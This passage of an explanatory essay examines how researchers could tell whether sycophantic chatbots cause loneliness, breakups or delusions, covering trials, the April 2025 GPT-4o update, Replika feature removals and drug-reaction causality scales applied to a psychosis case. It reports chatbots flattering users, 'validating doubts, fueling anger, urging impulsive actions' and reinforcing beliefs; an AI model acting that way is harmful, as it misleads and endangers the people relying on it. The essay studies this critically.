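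A shorter experiment with 592 people gives the idea some independent support. After one conversation about a personal problem, users of the sycophantic chatbot expected that making a chosen confidant understand them would take more effort (d = 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were larger when the confidant was a friend or relative rather than a romantic partner. If Nora is typical, the chatbot would have replaced talks with her sister before talks with Felix.

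None of this shows whether people would have been better off without a chatbot. The satisfaction scores of 5.51 and 5.70 both come from people who were using AI, because satisfaction was measured in surveys during the three weeks, and the group with no chatbot answered only the first and last surveys. Either score could be higher or lower than that of people who used no chatbot. *New study*, an article in the newsletter Techno Sapiens, reported that people "in the AI condition" became less satisfied with their human interactions. A reader would take that to mean that talking to AI made people less satisfied than not talking to it, which the trial didn't find.

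### Taking the chatbot away

To answer Felix's question about what would have happened without the app, researchers need a trial in which some people stop using AI. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, randomly assigning each person to stop for either 14 days or one. A browser extension blocked 36 web addresses of AI services and checked whether people had sent ChatGPT messages from another device.

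Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.028). People in the 14-day group also saw others in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations, and felt slightly better supported. Two weeks after the trial ended, they were still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. Their satisfaction with their social interactions rose by 0.14 standard deviations more, but this difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.053). The team found no effect on mood.

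The paper's abstract also reports a significant increase in time spent socialising. But in the detailed results, the difference in time averaged over the two weeks was not significant (p = 0.077), although it grew significantly over that period.

Nearly everyone in this trial used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only 3.2 per cent of the conversations the team collected were about relationships or personal reflection. So if AI made these people lonelier, flattering advice about their relationships is unlikely to be the reason. Some participants said that without AI they had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues. An assistant that answers such questions removes a reason to talk to somebody, whether or not it flatters the user.

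This may also explain why Ibrahim and colleagues detected no change in time spent with others. A sycophantic chatbot and a neutral one would displace the same phone call to a friend, so comparing them would not detect the displacement. The surveys linked chatbot use to less human contact, but that could be because lonely people turn to chatbots. The deactivation trial is better evidence that at least a little of the link comes from chatbot use reducing human contact.

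Uneven dropout may have biased this result. About 26 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out by the final survey, compared with 14 per cent of the 14-day group, probably because people earned a bonus of $80 for staying off AI for two weeks and only $5.71 for one day. If the people who left the one-day group were those whose social lives had improved, the people who remained would look lonelier than the full group. But this could explain the whole result only if the extra leavers had improved by roughly 0.7 standard deviations more than the people who stayed, which is a large difference. Zhao and colleagues also reweighted their data to correct for dropout and got similar estimates.

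Participants' expectations are harder to correct for. People who give up ChatGPT for two weeks know they are doing it, and if the study is about social life, they may look for improvements and find them. The comparison group's one-day break was meant to reduce this problem, but such a short break may not raise the same expectations.

The trial also left out the people who matter most for claims of severe harm, because participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. Someone who talks to a chatbot for 14 hours a day, or believes that a spirit called Kael speaks through it, would probably refuse. Stopping also differs from never having started. If Nora had deleted the app in June, she could have slept better within a week, but that would not have undone what she said to Felix in April.

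### Two trials with null results

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) also compared using a chatbot with not using one, but did so by assigning some of its 183 participants to use one. They chatted with Replika, an app that offers an artificial companion, for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. The others spent the time on word games such as Wordle, which are also solitary and involve typing into a device. At the end, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how people thought the activity had affected their relationships.

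The groups differed over time only in how much people wanted company or someone to talk to. On a five-point scale, the Replika users averaged 1.95 after a week and the word-game players 1.46, with a similar gap after two weeks. By day 21 the gap was no longer significant. It is not clear whether the temporary rise was good or bad, because a chatbot that satisfied people's need for company should have lowered this score, and one that drove them away from others might have lowered it too.

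This null result makes a large average effect from using Replika for ten minutes a day unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a small one. The analysis covered the 155 people who finished, about 78 in each group. A trial of that size has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about d = 0.45, but only about a 25% chance of detecting one of d = 0.2, which is the effect the sycophantic chatbot had on social satisfaction.

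Guingrich and Graziano put more weight on another finding, that participants who saw Replika as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater effect on their relationships (a correlation of 0.52). They consider seeing the chatbot as human a key mechanism and a possible cause for concern. But the experiment randomized who used Replika, not how humanlike they thought it was, so this correlation doesn't establish that seeing it as humanlike caused the effect. Some people may just be inclined to give high ratings, since participants who played word games instead showed a weaker version of the same correlation (0.33). The Replika users who saw it as most humanlike also tended to say that it had helped, and they did no better or worse than anyone else on the separate measure of social health.

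The four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published in 2025 also mixes random and non-random comparisons. It randomly assigned whether participants typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what kinds of conversation they had, and these differences had no significant overall effect on outcomes such as loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how long to talk each day. Those who talked longest ended up lonelier and more dependent, but like a survey, this doesn't show that longer use caused the difference, because lonely people may choose to talk longer.

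Everyone in the OpenAI–MIT trial used a chatbot, so its null result concerns only the differences between text and voice and between types of conversation. The result is consistent with ChatGPT making all the groups equally lonely, or with it helping them all.

### From small averages to rare disasters

An average effect of d = 0.2 sounds harmless, but a small shift in a whole population can matter a great deal to the few people who are already close to a crisis. Suppose that scores for some kind of strain follow a bell curve, and that a crisis befalls anyone whose score is more than three standard deviations above the original average. If chatbots raise everyone's score by d standard deviations, then

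share in crisis = 1 − Φ(3 − d),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Without chatbots, the share is 0.135 per cent. With d = 0.2, it is 0.256 per cent, or nearly twice as many. Among a million users, the number in crisis would rise from about 1,350 to about 2,560, while a typical user would hardly notice a change.

The calculation depends heavily on assuming that everyone shifts by the same amount. The next table keeps the crisis line where it was and changes only how the effect is spread across people.

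| Effect of the chatbot | Average shift | Share in crisis | Crises per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.256% | 2,560 |
| Everyone shifts by 0.2 except the 1% under most strain | 0.2 | 0.135% | 1,350 |
| One person in ten, chosen at random, shifts by 2 and the rest by nothing | 0.2 | 1.71% | 17,100 |
| Half the users get better and half get worse, so scores spread out by 10% | 0 | 0.32% | 3,200 |

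Three of these rows have nearly the same average effect, yet the number of extra crises ranges from none to almost 16,000 per million. In the last row, crises more than double even though the average effect is zero. A trial like the one with Replika would produce a null result for the last row, and would probably be too small to detect the change in spread. Researchers can improve on this by publishing the full distribution of scores in each group, including how many people got much worse.

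Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice responded more strongly on the study's main outcomes, and found that they did not. This makes it somewhat more believable that the effect is equal across people, but they checked only a few traits, and a family history of psychosis was not among them. A trial of 1,364 ordinary adults would also include very few people close to a first episode of psychosis.

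The bell curve also doesn't fit the satisfaction scores that the 0.2 came from. They averaged 5.70 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.95, so a bell curve would put about one person in twelve above 7, the top of the scale. The real scores must bunch near the top and trail off towards the bottom, and nobody can tell from the average how many people are in that lower tail.

Even with the right curve, the calculation assumes that what the trial measured also leads to the crisis, and that the shift lasts. This is conceivable for separation, although the participants rated their social interactions in general, most of which were not with a spouse. If 10 per cent of troubled marriages end in a year, and the same shift of 0.2 applied to whatever leads couples to separate, 14 per cent would end.

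The step is far less plausible for delusions. The same shift would roughly double the rate of first psychotic episodes among users, and psychiatrists would have noticed a rise that large. So either few people experience such a shift, or dissatisfaction with one's friends has little to do with psychosis. The tail calculation is a good reason not to dismiss small effects, but it gives no estimate of how many people chatbots harm.

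### Why no trial can aim at divorce or delusion

In a direct experiment, researchers would give a thousand couples a flattering chatbot, give another thousand none, and count the divorces in each group. This would answer Felix's general question better than any other study, but no ethics committee should approve it. Researchers may expose volunteers to some risk, but here the harm would be the outcome they were measuring, and the couples' children would bear the consequences without having consented. Researchers would also have to warn participants that the chatbot might end their marriages, and that warning would change how participants treated its advice.

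Delusions raise a further problem, because a participant who becomes psychotic may be unable to recognise it and withdraw. Responsible researchers would step in at the first worrying signs, so even if a trial did provoke delusions, it would end before they could learn whether the delusions would become severe.

Existing trials study much milder situations than breakups, estrangement or delusions. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) steered participants towards fairly low-stakes conflicts to limit distress, according to an earlier version of their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They also chose ambiguous situations, in which people's views could change. Both choices are sensible, but it is unclear whether they make the effects look larger or smaller than they would be in more serious cases. People may be easier to sway about a minor, ambiguous quarrel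 than about whether to leave a husband of eleven years. But the reverse may be true for someone who is exhausted and has asked the chatbot about nothing but her marriage for months.

Researchers therefore measure proxies, milder outcomes that they hope stand in for the serious one. Willingness to apologise, for example, is a proxy for whether a relationship survives. Suppose that 2,000 people quarrel with their partners and that a chatbot's affirmation affects them as it did the letter writers, so that 500 fewer apologise. The chatbot has caused one breakup if one in 500 missing apologies ends a relationship, and 50 if one in ten does. No experiment has measured how often a missing apology ends a relationship, and the rate surely varies between couples who quarrel twice a year and couples who quarrel every night.

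A proxy such as willingness to apologise can also make a helpful effect look harmful. In the imagined quarrels, forum voters had decided that the participant was at fault, so an apology was arguably the right response, but in the real quarrels nobody knew who was at fault. If Felix had been controlling Nora's money, a chatbot that made her less willing to apologise would have helped her, yet the trial would have counted the effect as harm.

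The proxies for delusion are even weaker. None of these trials set out to measure delusional beliefs, and the closest measure is how sure people felt. Affirmation made people surer that they were right than disapproval did, but in the three-week trial, users of the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than users of the neutral one. Being too sure of oneself in an everyday disagreement is also very different from believing that one can see the future. The chatbots in the three-week trial started each conversation with no memory of the last, and conversations ended after 20 turns at most, whereas the reported delusions grew over hundreds or thousands of messages.

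Trials that try to prevent harm face fewer objections. Researchers could recruit people who already discuss their marriages with a chatbot every week, and assign half of them to a version that asks about the partner's side and suggests going to bed at midnight. The others would keep their current chatbot, so nobody would face a greater risk than before. The researchers could count separations openly, because the aim would be to reduce them. They should also ask both partners afterwards whether they were glad to have stayed. A similar trial could count relapses among patients who have had a psychotic episode.

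If people using the gentler version had fewer separations or relapses, that would be the first experimental proof that the way a chatbot replies can contribute to either outcome. The comparison would only be with the chatbot people were already using.

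## Did harm rise and fall when the chatbots changed?

Companies often change how a chatbot talks to millions of users at once. If one version causes delusions or breakups, harm should rise when users receive it and fall when the company withdraws it. A change like this is a natural experiment, because it alters people's exposure for reasons outside their control. Nora may have opened the app because her marriage was failing, but her marriage didn't affect when the company released an update.

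### With and without the change

An interrupted time series is the simplest way to study such a change. Researchers count cases at regular intervals, estimate the trend before the change, and check whether later counts depart from it:

cases in month t = a + b × t + c × (1 after the change, 0 before) + d × (months since the change) + error.

Here b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump and d is any change in the trend. Suppose a clinic sees 10, 12, 14 and 16 patients with AI-associated delusions from January to April, then 25 in May, just after an update. If the old trend had continued, the clinic would have seen 18 in May, so the jump is 7 patients, not the full increase of 9 since April. But a newspaper article that prompted doctors to ask about chatbots in May could also explain those 7.

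Difference-in-differences deals with this problem by adding a group that the change did not reach:

effect = (after − before among the exposed) − (after − before among the unexposed).

In the invented example below, the chatbot Alder becomes more sycophantic and the chatbot Birch stays the same.

| Separations per 10,000 users in three months | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 80 | 110 | +30 |
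| Birch | 60 | 75 | +15 |

The estimated effect is 30 − 15, or 15 extra separations per 10,000 users. Alder's users separated more often from the start, but the subtraction removes that difference. The method assumes that Alder's figure would also have risen by 15 without the update. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. If Alder's figure would have risen by a quarter instead, as Birch's did, it would have reached 100 without the update, and the update's effect would be only 10.

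Researchers have already used this method to study AI tools, though not for breakups or delusions. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used it to study Italy's ban of ChatGPT and found that programmers who belonged to an organisation became less likely to release software. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) relied on a delay at Change.org, which gave its AI writing tool to Australians eleven weeks after Americans, Britons and Canadians. It compared people who had access with people who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. That was a good choice, because users decide whether to use a tool but not when their country gets it.

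### Four days in April

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model was "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions. The company began reversing the update on 28 April. The next day, Sam Altman announced that the reversal was complete for free users and that paying users would follow, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). ChatGPT had about 500 million users at the time.

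The update would make a good natural experiment, because it came suddenly, reached a huge number of users and ended within days. If it quickly set off crises, the daily number of crises should jump in the last days of April and drop in May. Nobody appears to have published daily counts.

An update that lasted about four days is a poor explanation for harm that builds up over months. If Nora's half-year with the chatbot was in 2025, the update was live for about four of her 150 evenings, and she had already started using phrases like "emotional neglect" in March.

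It is more plausible that GPT-4o was harmful throughout its time in ChatGPT, but that is a separate claim. The reversal only restored an earlier version of the model, which may also have been too agreeable. ChatGPT's version of GPT-4o also changed over time. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about AI, notes that it had received five major updates since its launch.

### When the reported crises began

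Among the 86 Human Line Project reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025, which could support suspicions about GPT-4o. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* mentions the April update as a possible reason, but also growing use of chatbots and a memory feature, added to ChatGPT the same month, that let it draw on a user's earlier conversations. Memory is the better candidate of the two product changes, because OpenAI reversed the update in April and the reported crises continued into the summer.

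The cluster may also result from the survey's dates. It collected reports from 7 August 2025 to 2 February 2026. If crises were equally common in every month and everyone waited four months before filling in the form, all the reported crises would have begun between 7 April and 2 October 2025, almost exactly the second and third quarters. Real delays vary, so some would fall outside those dates, but a form open for six months will mostly collect recent crises.

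The reports contain a possible comparison group. Of the 185 reports, 126 involve ChatGPT, and the other 59 involve other chatbots or don't identify one. If crises among users of other chatbots began in the same months, GPT-4o probably didn't cause the cluster.

### Twenty-four cases out of 28

Of Vanderbilt's 28 cases, 24 came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. According to Psychiatric News, the researchers said that this coincided with the model's documented sycophancy. But their study ran from 1 December 2022 to 15 April 2026, about 1,230 days, and about 700 of those days came after the release:

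700/1,230 ≈ 57 per cent, and 28 × 0.57 ≈ 16.

If the cases had been evenly spaced over time, about 16 would have come after GPT-4o. The chance of 24 or more coming after it would then be about one in 800, so the number of recorded cases did rise.

Growth in use could explain nearly all of that rise. Suppose ChatGPT grew steadily from no users in December 2022 to 500 million weekly users in April 2025, then to 700 million at the end of July and 900 million in February 2026. About 84 per cent of ChatGPT use during the study would then have come after GPT-4o's release.

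| If cases had been in proportion to | Share after GPT-4o's release | Cases out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 57% | 16 |
| ChatGPT's weekly users | 84% | 23 |
| What Vanderbilt recorded | 86% | 24 |

This is a rough estimate, because psychiatric patients in Nashville may have taken up ChatGPT earlier or later than the rest of the world. If only 75 per cent of their use came after the release, the expected number would be 21, and the three extra cases could easily be due to chance. Detection bias could also explain them.

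The category "after GPT-4o's release" is also misleading, because OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in August 2025. For about eight of the 23 months after the release, most users were no longer using GPT-4o. A patient who became ill in March 2026 counts towards the 24 but had probably been using a later model.

None of this shows that chatbots in general are harmless. If every version of ChatGPT caused psychosis at the same rate per user, cases would also rise in proportion to use. The dates can only help show whether GPT-4o was worse than other versions, and so far they give little reason to think it was.

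### Claude's rise in the same summer

Anthropic's data show an increase at about the same time. Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, judgments or actions rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025.

OpenAI's update can't have changed what Claude wrote, so Claude's users resemble a group that wasn't exposed to it. A rise among them is slight evidence against blaming GPT-4o for what happened to ChatGPT users that summer. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic released two new models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, shortly before the rise.

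Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the increase to those models alone, because it built up over several months instead of jumping when the models came out. People did talk to Claude more about high-risk subjects such as relationships, but the risk also rose within those subjects. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude. The people who rate conversations may also have changed. For example, if Claude made fewer coding mistakes, fewer programmers would have had a reason to complain, and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample even if they had not become more common.

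### Grief is not evidence of harm

Researchers have paid more attention to what happens when a company takes a chatbot away. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companion app Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. Replika responded by removing erotic role-play for users everywhere. De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, compared 12,793 Replika forum posts from before and after 3 February. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60.

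The team compared the change with the same period a year earlier, in case posts usually become more negative in February. The negative share of posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by 1 point in 2022, so the difference-in-differences was 12 points. When they instead used another Replika update as the comparison, after which the negative share fell by 4 points, the result was 15 points. This is convincing evidence that the removal upset people, but weaker evidence of how many, because posts rose from about 93 a day to 374, and many of the new ones may have come from people who seldom wrote when they were content. Following the same users before and after the removal would avoid that problem.

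De Freitas and colleagues conclude that the removal led to mourning and worse mental health. That is a harm, but it comes from losing the chatbot and does not show that having it was harmful. People also grieve for things that made their lives better. In another part of the research, 120 Replika users imagined losing various things and rated how much they would mourn each. Replika averaged 64 out of 100 and a pet 75, but the pet's higher score is not evidence that pets harm their owners. Grief does not prove that the chatbot was good for users either, since people who give up cigarettes also suffer.

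To learn whether having the chatbot did harm, researchers would need to wait until the grief had faded, then check whether users were sleeping better, seeing more of their friends or getting on better with their partners. They had little time to do this, because Replika let existing users restore the feature after seven weeks.

Zhao and colleagues did look for such benefits in a trial in which they paid people to give up AI. Of those who stopped for two weeks, about 42 per cent said their social lives had improved, 42 per cent reported little or no change, and 9 per cent described a mixed or worse result. But they mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks, so their experience is a poor guide to losing a companion chatbot.

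### GPT-4o's two removals

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, and scheduled its retirement for 13 February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Studies of these events mostly describe the protests. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning". In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), users write as if OpenAI had taken away a trusted colleague. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted about 57,000 posts from the campaign to keep the model and found that 30 per cent were about users' experiences with GPT-4o or their trust in OpenAI. These posts are unlikely to record cases where losing the model helped a relationship, because a woman whose husband started talking to her again would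 have had no reason to join the campaign.

The August removal allows a comparison that nobody seems to have made. Free users lost GPT-4o for good, while paying users could soon return to it. If GPT-4o was especially harmful, crises should have fallen more among free users. Researchers would have to group people by whether they were paying in July, before the removal, because the users most attached to GPT-4o could have started paying to get it back, and that alone would make the paying group look worse.

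The final retirement is less useful because it affected so few people. OpenAI reported that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, or about 900,000 people if that share applied to 900 million weekly users. At the average adult rate, about 240 of them would have a first psychotic episode in a year. Even if GPT-4o doubled their risk, retiring it would prevent only about 240 first episodes a year worldwide, too few to show up in any country's statistics.

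### Limits on companion apps

Character.AI ended open-ended conversations for users under 18 on 25 November 2025. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds, who lost access, with 18-year-olds, who kept it and are otherwise much the same. But *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) points out that users can easily sign up with a false age. If 40 per cent of the minors had registered as adults, the average effect on all minors would be only 60 per cent of the effect on those who lost access. No study of the change appears to have measured breakups, estrangement or delusions. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) reports that some users supported protecting minors but felt that age restrictions took away a way of coping. Any study should therefore look for harm from the restriction as well as benefits.

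China's new rules for companion chatbots took effect on 15 July 2026 and affected many services at once. *When AI Companions Disappear* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some providers restricted or retired the companions users had created, while others adjusted theirs and kept them running. The study used 89 social media posts and the discussions below them to examine how users reacted, but it did not examine whether their lives got better or worse. Researchers could compare users of the two kinds of service, but they would find it hard to rule out that providers shut down the riskier companions first. The government had also published the rules three months before they took effect, so some users may have left before July.

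### Reddit users who took up Replika

An earlier study led by the same researcher, *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), did compare outcomes, but for people who started using a companion rather than people who lost one. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues identified Replika users on Reddit by phrases such as "my Replika". They treated each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the start of use, and collected everything that person wrote on Reddit for a year before and a year after. They matched 1,984 of these users with people who had similar posting habits and language. One comparison group posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third about neither.

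The share of posts with signs of loneliness rose by 0.44 to 0.58 percentage points more among Replika users than in the comparison groups. The share with signs of suicidal thoughts rose by 0.61 to 1.39 points more. These results are worrying, and the ChatGPT group makes it less likely that they reflect a general interest in AI. But Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation, and at least three things other than harm from Replika could explain why its users started to sound more distressed.

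A user's first forum post may come long after their first conversation with Replika. Yuan and colleagues found their users through posts from January 2023 to February 2025, a period that includes the removal of erotic role-play. De Freitas and colleagues counted almost 13,000 posts in Replika forums in just January and February 2023, compared with 47,923 posts in the 25 months that Yuan and colleagues searched. Many people may have first posted because they had just lost the companion they loved. The study would then count their distress at losing the companion as an effect of starting to use Replika. Repeating the analysis without everyone who first posted in the weeks after the removal would show how much this affects the results.

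The subject of the posts may be another reason. By definition, nobody in the Replika group had posted in a Replika forum before their start date. People there discuss companionship and loneliness, so a program that looks for lonely language will probably find more of it in someone's posts after they join, even if they feel no lonelier. Researchers could check this by measuring only their posts in other forums.

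Some people may also have turned to Replika after a death or a breakup, which would have made them sadder at about the time they started using it. One man whom the team interviewed had lost his girlfriend and chose a chatbot character who resembled her. Difference-in-differences removes stable differences between people, but not the effect of an event like this. Yuan and colleagues checked for parallel trends by looking at smoothed graphs of the year before the first post, but a decline that began only a week or two before that post would be easy to miss.

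### Comparing a person with themselves

Instead of looking for similar people, researchers can compare each person with themselves at other times. In a self-controlled study, they take people who all had the outcome and calculate

rate ratio = (events in exposed weeks/number of exposed weeks)/(events in other weeks/number of other weeks).

Suppose 100 patients with schizophrenia each relapse once in a year, and each uses a chatbot heavily for 10 weeks and hardly at all for the other 42. If 40 of the relapses occur in weeks of heavy use, the relapse rate in those weeks is (40/1,000)/(60/4,200) = 2.8 times the rate in the other weeks. Genes, childhood and a family history of psychosis can't explain the difference, because they are the same in every week of the year.

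Sleep and mood change from week to week, however, so confounding and reverse causation are still possible. Studying changes that patients didn't make themselves would help. For instance, researchers could compare the same people's relapses in the weeks just before and after the update of 25 April.

The method works best when exposure starts and stops and its effect appears quickly. It would be of little use in Nora's case, because she used the chatbot almost every evening from January to June and had no weeks without it to compare. The weeks before January are a poor substitute, as the marriage may have been better then. Weeks after the separation would also be misleading, since living alone might make her use the chatbot more.

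### Outcomes a chatbot could not affect

Researchers can test any of these designs on an outcome that chatbots can't plausibly change, such as appendicitis. If heavy users also seem to get appendicitis more often after an update, something other than the chatbot explains the increase. Perhaps more of the hospital's patients now use chatbots.

Vanderbilt could run a similar check using its existing notes on the 17 patients whose chatbot use was neutral. If mentions of neutral use rose after May 2024 as fast as the harmful cases did, growth in use and better record-keeping would be enough to explain the timing. With only 17 patients the answer would be uncertain, but other hospitals could add their own cases.

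For couples, a good way to check the comparison is to count the divorces that courts complete in the month after an update. Most of those couples filed long before the update, so it can't have caused their decisions. If completed divorces seem to jump immediately among users of the updated chatbot, the comparison is faulty.

### What a study of breakups would need

Court records give the date a marriage legally ended, but researchers need to know when the couple stopped living together. They also need to know how often each partner used a chatbot, which version they used and whether they discussed the relationship with it. OpenAI knows which version Nora was using on a given evening, but not when she moved out, unless she says so.

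The study would have to be large. Suppose that one per cent of ChatGPT's 500 million users in April 2025, or 5 million people, were discussing a troubled relationship, and that 10 per cent of such relationships end each year. About 41,000 would end in an ordinary month, and chance would usually change that by no more than about 400. If the update caused a 5 per cent rise, it would add roughly 2,050 breakups, which would be easy to see. In a survey of 5,000 such people, about 41 relationships would end in a month, give or take 13 by chance, and a 5 per cent rise would add only two, too few to detect.

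A company could make this question much easier to answer by releasing its next update in stages. It could give the new version to a random half of the users who agree to take part and to the rest three months later. Once a month, it could ask everyone whether they still live with their partner and when they last spoke to their parents or children. The company would also have to publish the result even if the new version ended more relationships than the old one.

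## Can anyone say what caused a particular case?

Felix could learn from a perfect study of an update how many marriages it ended, but not whether his was one of them. Doctors face the same problem when a patient falls ill after taking a new drug, because most such illnesses also occur without the drug. Drug safety specialists have therefore developed rules for judging single cases, and some of these rules also suit chatbots.

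### How doctors judge a suspected drug reaction

*Causality, Severity, Preventability and Predictability Assessments Scales for Adverse Drug Reactions* (Manjhi, Singh and Kumar, 2024) lists four basic criteria for judging whether a drug caused a reaction. The reaction should follow the drug at a plausible interval, fade when the patient stops taking it (dechallenge) and come back when the patient takes it again (rechallenge). The doctor also has to consider other explanations, such as a second drug or an underlying disease.

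The World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden use these criteria to sort cases into six categories, the WHO-UMC system. A case is "probable" if the timing fits, the reaction fades after the patient stops taking the drug and other explanations are unlikely. It is only "possible" if a disease or another drug could also explain it, and "unlikely" if the timing fits poorly and something else explains it better. Two further categories cover cases that need more data and cases that nobody can judge. The top category, "certain", also requires an objective and specific medical event. A delusion that a chatbot encouraged looks much like any other delusion, so such a case would probably not qualify.

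The Naranjo scale, from the University of Toronto, assigns points to similar criteria. According to LiverTox, an American government reference on liver damage from drugs, a total of 9 or more makes the drug a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible" and 0 or less "doubtful". An answer of "do not know" always scores 0.

| Question | Yes | No | Equivalent for a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
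| 1. Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Published case reports |
| 2. Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Dates of the first conversation and first symptom |
| 3. Did it improve when the patient stopped? | +1 | 0 | A period without the chatbot |
| 4. Did it return when the patient resumed? | +2 | −1 | A return to the chatbot |
| 5. Could something else have caused it alone? | −1 | +2 | The same question |
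| 6. Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | None |
| 7. Was the drug at a toxic level in the blood? | +1 | 0 | None |
| 8. Was it worse at a higher dose? | +1 | 0 | Hours or messages per day |
| 9. Did the patient react similarly to such a drug before? | +1 | 0 | An earlier episode during chatbot use |
| 10. Does objective evidence confirm the event? | +1 | 0 | A doctor's examination |

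Without questions 6 and 7, the highest possible score is 11, so a chatbot could still be rated a "definite" cause. But one plausible alternative cause lowers the maximum to 8. People who become psychotic have often slept badly, taken drugs or been under great strain, so few cases will be rated above "probable".

Two of the scoring rules matter a great deal for chatbots. Under question 3, improvement doesn't count if it came from treating the underlying illness, and most patients with delusions receive antipsychotic drugs within hours of reaching hospital. Under question 5, a risk factor such as a family history of psychosis doesn't count as an alternative cause. Several nights without sleep may count, because sleep loss might bring on an episode by itself.

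Trained assessors often disagree even about whether a drug caused a particular reaction. *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment* reports that seven investigators judged 37 published cases with a similar tool and reached a kappa of only 0.43. LiverTox cites a comparison in which two reviewers applied the Naranjo scale to 225 suspected liver injuries and agreed on 45 per cent of them. Chatbot cases will probably produce more disagreement, because assessors have no standard dose of conversation to refer to and no blood test for delusions.

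### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) gives a full account of the patient with a delusion about her dead brother. Pierre had already described her delusion to Live Science. "Ms. A" was 26 and worked in medicine. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant for ADHD, and had never been psychotic or manic. After what she called a "36-hour sleep deficit" while on call, she began using GPT-4o, her first chatbot. She spent another sleepless night asking it about her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier.

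Several hours later, she was admitted to a psychiatric hospital in an agitated state. She believed that she could communicate with her brother and that ChatGPT was testing her. Doctors paused the stimulant, tapered the antidepressant and tried three antipsychotics in turn. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days.

On a strict reading of the Naranjo rules, the chatbot scores +2 because the delusions followed its use, +1 because doctors observed them, and −1 because sleep loss or the stimulant could have caused them. Her recovery adds no points because she was taking antipsychotics, so the total is 2, which is classed as "possible". The WHO-UMC category would also be "possible".

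The stimulant scores 3, which includes a point under question 1 because methylphenidate's warnings already mention psychosis. According to LiverTox, an assessor who suspects several drugs should score each one and blame the one with the highest score. Here the assessor would blame the stimulant over the chatbot because of a single point it earned for having been on the market longer, which is a poor reason.

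A better argument for blaming the chatbot is that it may have been the new factor that week. The woman worked on call, so she had probably lost sleep before, and she may have taken the stimulant for years. But Pierre and colleagues don't say how long she had taken the drug or how she had coped with earlier sleepless shifts. Those two facts would help more than seeing more of the chat log.

Three months later the delusions returned, which looks like the rechallenge that doctors seldom get. In their abstract, Pierre and colleagues say that before the relapse she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and continued to use chatbots heavily. Their full account adds that her psychiatrist had also restarted venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and that she had slept little because of air travel. Antidepressants can set off mania in people with bipolar disorder, and her doctors had not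 ruled out that she had it.

Five factors that can each be present or absent make 32 combinations, and Ms. A experienced only a few of them. Isolating the chatbot's effect would have required her to resume using it while her medication and sleep stayed the same. No responsible doctor would arrange that for someone who had just recovered from psychosis. The rechallenge also tested a different model, because ChatGPT had switched her to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

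Pierre and colleagues note that her second set of delusions arose largely without ChatGPT's encouragement, and that this supports the view that chatbots may be more coincidental than causal. It is evidence that she could relapse without a flattering chatbot, but it is weaker evidence about the first episode, because a person who has already had a delusion may need less prompting to have it again. Sleep loss is the most consistent candidate for a cause, since it came shortly before both episodes, but she was talking to ChatGPT on the second sleepless night before her first admission.

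An assessor more willing to blame the chatbot could score the same facts much higher. They could add five points, for a total of 7, or "probable", by counting later publications as conclusive reports, her recovery as improvement after stopping, the relapse as a return of symptoms after resuming, and the long night as a higher dose. All five points require treating uncertain answers as "yes", and the LiverTox instructions rule out at least two of them.

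### A mania that followed mushrooms

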